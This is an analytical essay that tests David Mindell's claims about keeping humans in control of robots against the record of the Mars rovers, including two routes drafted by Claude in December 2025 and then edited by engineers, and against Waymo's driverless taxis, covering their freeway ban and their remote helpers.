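The planner's effect on the amount of science done is harder to measure. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10 percent. An earlier, informal analysis by Chien covered only optional activities, which run if there is time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, 96 percent of them ran successfully, and they added about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had definitely planned. Chien thinks the planner helps more by leaving the rover with more charge at the end of the day, so that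 it can skip some of the sols it would have spent recharging and finish a long investigation sooner. That makes a total gain above 10 percent plausible. But no second Perseverance ran on fixed schedules over the same ground for comparison, and much of the evidence comes from the people who built the planner.

In the first months, the rover had to discard about 20 percent of the energy it saved because its battery had reached its charge limit. The project aimed for people to plan a sol in five hours, but by early 2025 they still took six and a half on average.

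### The route

AutoNav works between waypoints set in advance. Human drivers chose those waypoints for 28 years. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along routes drafted by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

Claude did this work on Earth. JPL says Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in a language that dates from Spirit and Opportunity.

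The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Part of the path ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that stretch of the route more precisely.

This does not fit well with JPL's announcement, which described a route made "without the input of human route planners" and said the AI had used the same imagery that those planners use. The drivers contributed to the route, and they had a better view of at least one hazard. It is fairer to say that Claude drafted the route and people edited and approved it. The division of work on Mars had not changed. The rover received waypoints, as it would have from a human planner, and its own software compared possible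 paths between them as it drove.

The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. That figure comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would choose a bad route or how often reviewers would miss one. JPL's account of the distance record suggests that the practice had not become routine by October 2026, since it still describes the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

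### Targets and stops

Software has taken over less of the work of choosing what to study. Chien lists AEGIS, a program that picks instrument targets by itself, among the autonomous systems on Perseverance. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the end of the rover's arm, can adapt its data collection to what it finds in a rock. But the science team still chooses the rocks that matter most. In 2025, with eight sample tubes left, the scientists asked for a way to empty a full tube in case they found something better. The engineers provided a method, and the scientists decide whether to leave a sample unsealed so that its tube can be emptied later.

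The rover has always made emergency stops itself, because a command from Earth would arrive too late, but people decide how readily it stops. Clancey quotes Steve Squyres's complaint that Spirit and Opportunity were "easily frightened into immobility by small rocks". Squyres hoped that new software would make them less quick to stop.

Perseverance had a similar problem in late 2024, on ground so featureless that its software could not tell from the pictures how far it had moved. It stopped short on two drives. For the next drive, on December 3, the planners replaced the usual rule with a requirement for one successful measurement every 20 meters. Maimone and colleagues explain that the planners did this because the ground was firm and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 meters without moving. After 26 meters the rover reached terrain with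 more features, and the measurements worked again.

People make the same kind of judgment about the arm. In July 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a rock so small that it would probably turn under the tool. The engineers concluded that this might make the arm stop but would not damage the rover, and let them try. The rock moved and the arm stopped itself, but by then the hole was deep enough to study.

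| Decision | Spirit and Opportunity, 2004 | Perseverance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific question | Scientists | Scientists |
| Target | Scientists, by consensus | Scientists, with software picking some additional targets |
| Route | Rover planners | Rover planners; Claude drafted two routes in December 2025, which engineers edited |
| Path | Mostly rover planners; AutoNav was used for about 5 percent of the distance | Mostly AutoNav, within limits set by rover planners |
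| Timing | People on Earth, helped by scheduling software, who fixed it in advance | On Board Planner, within windows set by people |
| Emergency stop | The rover, under rules set by people | The rover, under rules that people set and sometimes relax |

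## Whether the rovers support Mindell's argument

Mindell's supporters and his critics could both cite the way people and software now share the work on Perseverance, so it helps to break his argument into steps:

1. Every useful robot works inside a wrapper of human control, meaning the human goals, limits and checks that surround it.
2. Whatever engineers program in advance rests on assumptions, which can fail in a place where people could see more.
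3. When a robot leaves the laboratory and lives or money depend on it, people cut its autonomy back.

Mindell concludes that engineers should aim for autonomy that people can adjust and control, rather than full autonomy. He does not number the steps of his argument, but all of them are in his 2015 talk at Google, where he also said, "I could be wrong in 20 years." Later evidence can therefore count against him, and more than half of those 20 years have passed.

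### The wrapper of human control

Mindell argues that "the machine that operates entirely independently of human direction is a useless machine", because people send a robot out for a purpose and want something back. The undersea vehicles that he and his colleagues considered autonomous go down for a day or two, follow a set of tracks, and return to the ship to recharge and deliver their data. He also describes a car built for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a Pentagon contest for driverless vehicles. People had to set the 1,300 parameters in its configuration file by hand.

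Spirit and Opportunity fit this description easily, but so does almost any tool. A thermostat has a wrapper, because somebody chooses the temperature. Mindell's examples of autonomous weapons include the landmine. People design and bury it for a reason, but after that nobody decides whom it kills. If a landmine counts as under human control, a wrapper doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment when it matters.

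Mindell's best reply is that he is asking where the people are and when they act, and the answer differs for each machine. People act only once with a landmine, beforehand, whereas Opportunity's team met every day to look at what the last plan had produced. This question is a good way to describe a system, but an engineer can't use it to decide how much to leave to people. A rover that received new aims once a year would be inside a wrapper just as much as one that received them every morning. Any case for keeping people closely involved has to rest on the assumptions built into programs and on what happened when robots went into the field.

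### Kinsey's vehicle

James Kinsey came to the Deep Submergence Laboratory 20 years after Mindell, with plans for autonomous undersea vehicles that would find hydrothermal vents, or hot springs on the seafloor. He built probabilistic models of how the plume from a vent spreads through the water, so that a vehicle could detect a faint trace and follow it to the source. Over time he decided that he had "focused on the wrong aspects of autonomy". In ocean exploration the tasks are poorly defined and the surroundings keep changing, so a model that worked on one dive might be wrong on the next.

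Kinsey also found that people could not tell what a self-directed vehicle was doing. It might suddenly head southwest, and he would wonder, "Is that a malfunction, or is it a part of the decision tree?" The vehicles were expensive, and people wanted to know where theirs were.

These are separate problems. Engineers can make a machine's decisions easier to follow without taking the decisions away from it, as JPL did with the Crosscheck tool for Perseverance. A short message naming the trace his vehicle was following might have reassured Kinsey. But it would not have given the vehicle the context it lacked, and that lack of context is the problem that matters most to Mindell's argument.

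On Mars, however, the same reasoning can count against the people. Wagstaff's (2008) talk *Smart Robots on Mars* explained how JPL drove Spirit and Opportunity. In blind driving, drivers used the previous day's pictures to write a list of moves and turns, which the rover followed without checking the ground ahead. But the rovers could travel farther in a day than the pictures showed, so drivers generally let the rover find its own way once the list ran out. Its software sorted the ground ahead into safe, questionable and dangerous squares, compared 48 possible movements, and picked the safest one that also led toward the next waypoint.

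The rovers paid for this in speed. They typically drove blind at 3.75 centimeters a second but generally managed less than 1 centimeter a second when finding their own way. Over 100 meters, that comes to:

100 m ÷ 0.0375 m per second ≈ 2,700 seconds, or about 45 minutes

100 m ÷ 0.01 m per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes

The drivers accepted a pace almost four times slower because the alternative was to stop where their pictures ended.

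People also program the list of moves for a blind drive in advance. They base it on the previous day's pictures, and if it is wrong, nobody on Earth can correct it in time. If a rise hides a hollow, the rover's cameras record the hollow long before anyone in Pasadena knows about it. For hazards, the point about assumptions is therefore a reason to let the rover decide more.

A defender of Mindell can narrow the claim to questions about what observations mean. The rover has to deal with a slope on the spot, but a geologist loses little by taking a night to consider whether a pale layer of rock changes the accepted history of a crater. Kinsey's problem was partly of this kind, since whether a faint trace is worth following depends on the purpose of the expedition. The narrower claim is convincing, but it only gives people a reason to keep making the scientific decisions, not to keep driving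 the rover.

A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias thought Mindell's arguments applied mainly to older AI, in which engineers write the rules by hand, and wanted to see one that covered machine learning. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write a model of a plume, but the choice of examples builds in assumptions that are harder to inspect than Kinsey's equations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that driverless taxis keep running into situations they have no script for, so machine learning has made the problem rarer but hasn't eliminated it.

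### Whether people cut autonomy back

Mindell told his audience at Google, "We have reined in the autonomy time and time again." He pointed to the space shuttle, which had an automatic landing system that no crew ever used. Instead, the system's calculations moved a cue on a display, and the commander followed it by hand with a joystick. Some airlines have also moved away from automatic landing toward such displays.

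The history of the rovers mostly goes against Mindell's argument, and already did before he wrote his book. Wagstaff reports that in 2007, three years after Spirit and Opportunity landed, JPL sent them software that could plan drives of up to 50 meters and a program that searched pictures for dust devils. Until then, a rover had to sit still photographing the horizon and then send every picture to Earth, where a scientist looked for the ones that showed dust devils. Over 26 sols the program found dust devils in 30 percent of the pictures, so sending only those could save up to 70 percent of the transmission capacity. Wagstaff developed such software and naturally favored it, but JPL did upload these programs to the same rovers that Mindell uses as his example.

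Engineers gave Perseverance much more autonomy than earlier rovers. Their caution with a rover they could not replace slowed them down more than it limited how much autonomy they eventually added.

A defender can reply that people still choose the aims, set the limits, and could take back any of these decisions. This is true, and it fits Mindell's conclusion well, because adjustable autonomy can be adjusted upward. But it means abandoning the claim that autonomy shrinks in the field. It also makes the "perfect five" vague, since a team could use that name for any arrangement short of level 10. The more useful part of Mindell's standard is that people should be able to see what the automation is doing and change it. The rover team broadly meets that test even when AutoNav is driving, and a badly designed system with much less automation could fail it.

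### Drawing a route and checking one

The routes that Claude drafted in December 2025 raise the question of whether people lose judgment when they hand over a task or only exercise it elsewhere. Mindell addressed this in 2015, when a man at Google asked whether a car's computer should be able to overrule a driver who does something dangerous. Mindell said this moves the judgment from the person in the car to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". Those people have more time and are less tired, but they can't see what the driver sees.

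On this view, people used their judgment to check the Mars routes instead of drawing them. The engineers did exercise that judgment when they changed the stretch between the sand ripples. But someone who draws a route has to consider the ground on either side and choose among alternatives. A reviewer looks for faults in a route that is already drawn, and so may never consider a better one.

The reviewers also had ground-level pictures, an advantage that may not last. If a later system gets those pictures too, the reviewers will contribute only their experience, and they will gain less of it if they rarely draw routes themselves. Another member of the Google audience had a similar worry, saying that after two years in the United States he could no longer drive a stick shift. Mindell agreed that people lose manual skills they don't practice.

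JPL could find out how serious this is by having planners draw some routes before they see the AI's draft, then comparing the two. Until someone does that, it is fair to say that people kept the final decision about the route, but unclear whether they put as much thought into it as before.

### From Mars to the road

Mindell drew on the extreme environments he had studied when he predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) gives his reasons. Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, rely on perfectly updated maps and avoid every software glitch. He also didn't think people would be comfortable handing their driving to "a big, opaque corporation". Speaking at Google, he said he was happy for drivers to text in a traffic jam, but he had trouble imagining anyone asleep in the back on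 the highway.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. In California alone, it completed 4.08 million rides between July and September 2026, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Mindell's wording is partly defensible, because he was comparing driverless cars with other kinds and most cars still have drivers. But he underestimated the technology, and he was wrong about the social obstacle, at least for the people taking about 51,000 rides a day in September.

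In *Missing Engagement*, posted on Overcoming Bias about 75 days after Mindell's book came out, the economist Robin Hanson complained that nobody who expected rapid automation had bothered to answer Mindell. Readers then gave reasons in the comments why Mindell might be wrong. One pointed out that a driverless car doesn't have to be perfect, because the alternative is human drivers, and 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013. Another argued that removing the pilot saves an airline relatively little, whereas a driverless car is enormously valuable to everyone who cannot drive.

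Economically, cars differ from rovers even more than they do from airliners. A rover is slow, very expensive and has no replacement nearby, so a large staff to look after it is worth the cost. The mission also exists to serve the scientists on that staff, so removing them would defeat its purpose. A passenger in a driverless taxi usually doesn't want to drive, and a large part of the company's aim is to avoid paying a driver for each car.

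Some conditions on Mars also favor autonomy. A rover meets no pedestrians or traffic, and if its software cannot find a safe path, it can usually stop and wait until the next day for help. Mindell told his Google audience that engineers had solved unmanned flight 20 years earlier but were only beginning to think about flying unmanned aircraft among other people. By the same reasoning, AutoNav's success on an empty planet is weak evidence that a car can drive itself in a city.

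Waymo's cars still have trouble dealing with other people. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the order. Three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets and issued a recall, delivered as a software update, that covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand.

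In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering one of these police slowdowns soon after moving to California. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Mindell had made much the same point on the podcast EconTalk, where he said that people "muddle through" when a stop sign is down or a traffic light is broken. One of Hanson's readers quotes the passage.

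The freeway ban is good evidence for Mindell's view that assumptions fail in the field and that people respond by cutting autonomy back. It is weaker evidence of where driverless cars are heading. Waymo had already stopped using freeways once in 2026, for more than two months, and resumed at the end of July. In August, California approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area. So far the cutbacks have interrupted the growth of driverless service without reversing it.

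### The people who help the taxis

Driverless taxis do have a wrapper of human control, which includes remote helpers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) investigated seven companies and found that they still relied on these helpers to get their cars through difficult driving situations. Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the companies told Markey how often the helpers stepped in.

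The California data give a figure for Waymo. Between July and September its cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance while driving 33.3 million miles:

161,824 stops ÷ 4.08 million rides ≈ 4 stops for every 100 rides

33.3 million miles ÷ 161,824 stops ≈ 206 miles between stops

Mindell could fairly say that this is not full autonomy, but it is also far from his recommendation to keep the human "deeply involved in the experience" of driving. Each helper on duty covers about 43 cars, while Opportunity had 37 scientists, not counting the engineers. If both arrangements support the same theory, the theory leaves out how many people each vehicle needs, which is the difference that matters most to anyone designing a taxi service.

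Mindell's question about who makes the decisions holds up better than his prediction. In a radio interview about the book, summarized by MIT News, he said that "all software embeds human values in one way or another." At Google, he gave the example of a drive to the grocery store, where speed, fuel economy and safety may conflict. Somebody has to rank them, and he thought it "might as well be you rather than somebody behind closed doors". Even if a driverless taxi is safe and popular, the company can still be the one that decides the ranking.

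### Vertesi on replacement

Janet Vertesi, who studied the rover team closely, attacks what she calls the "replacement myth", much as Mindell does. Vertesi (2023) argues in *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI* that the best human-robot teams extend what people can do. A rover's camera filters pick up infrared light that human eyes cannot see, and scientists then work out together what the pictures mean. She writes that the rover's AI "cannot generate scientific findings".

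She also warns that many designers see combining people and machines as a step toward replacing the people, and leave them with "ghost work", dull piecemeal tasks that the designers hope to automate later. A company could follow Mindell's advice to keep people in the system and still give them jobs like these.

Vertesi thinks many of the ethical problems with AI vanish when companies build teams like NASA's. But the rover team had an easier time than most employers would, because there were no geologists on Mars for Spirit to replace. Route planning is a fairer test of her claim, since people at JPL already do that work and AI has now done some of it.

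Waymo's remote helpers are even closer to what she describes. If engineers treat every call for help as a fault to fix, each improvement in the software removes some of the helpers' work. But the cars needed help as often in the summer of 2026 as in the spring, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.
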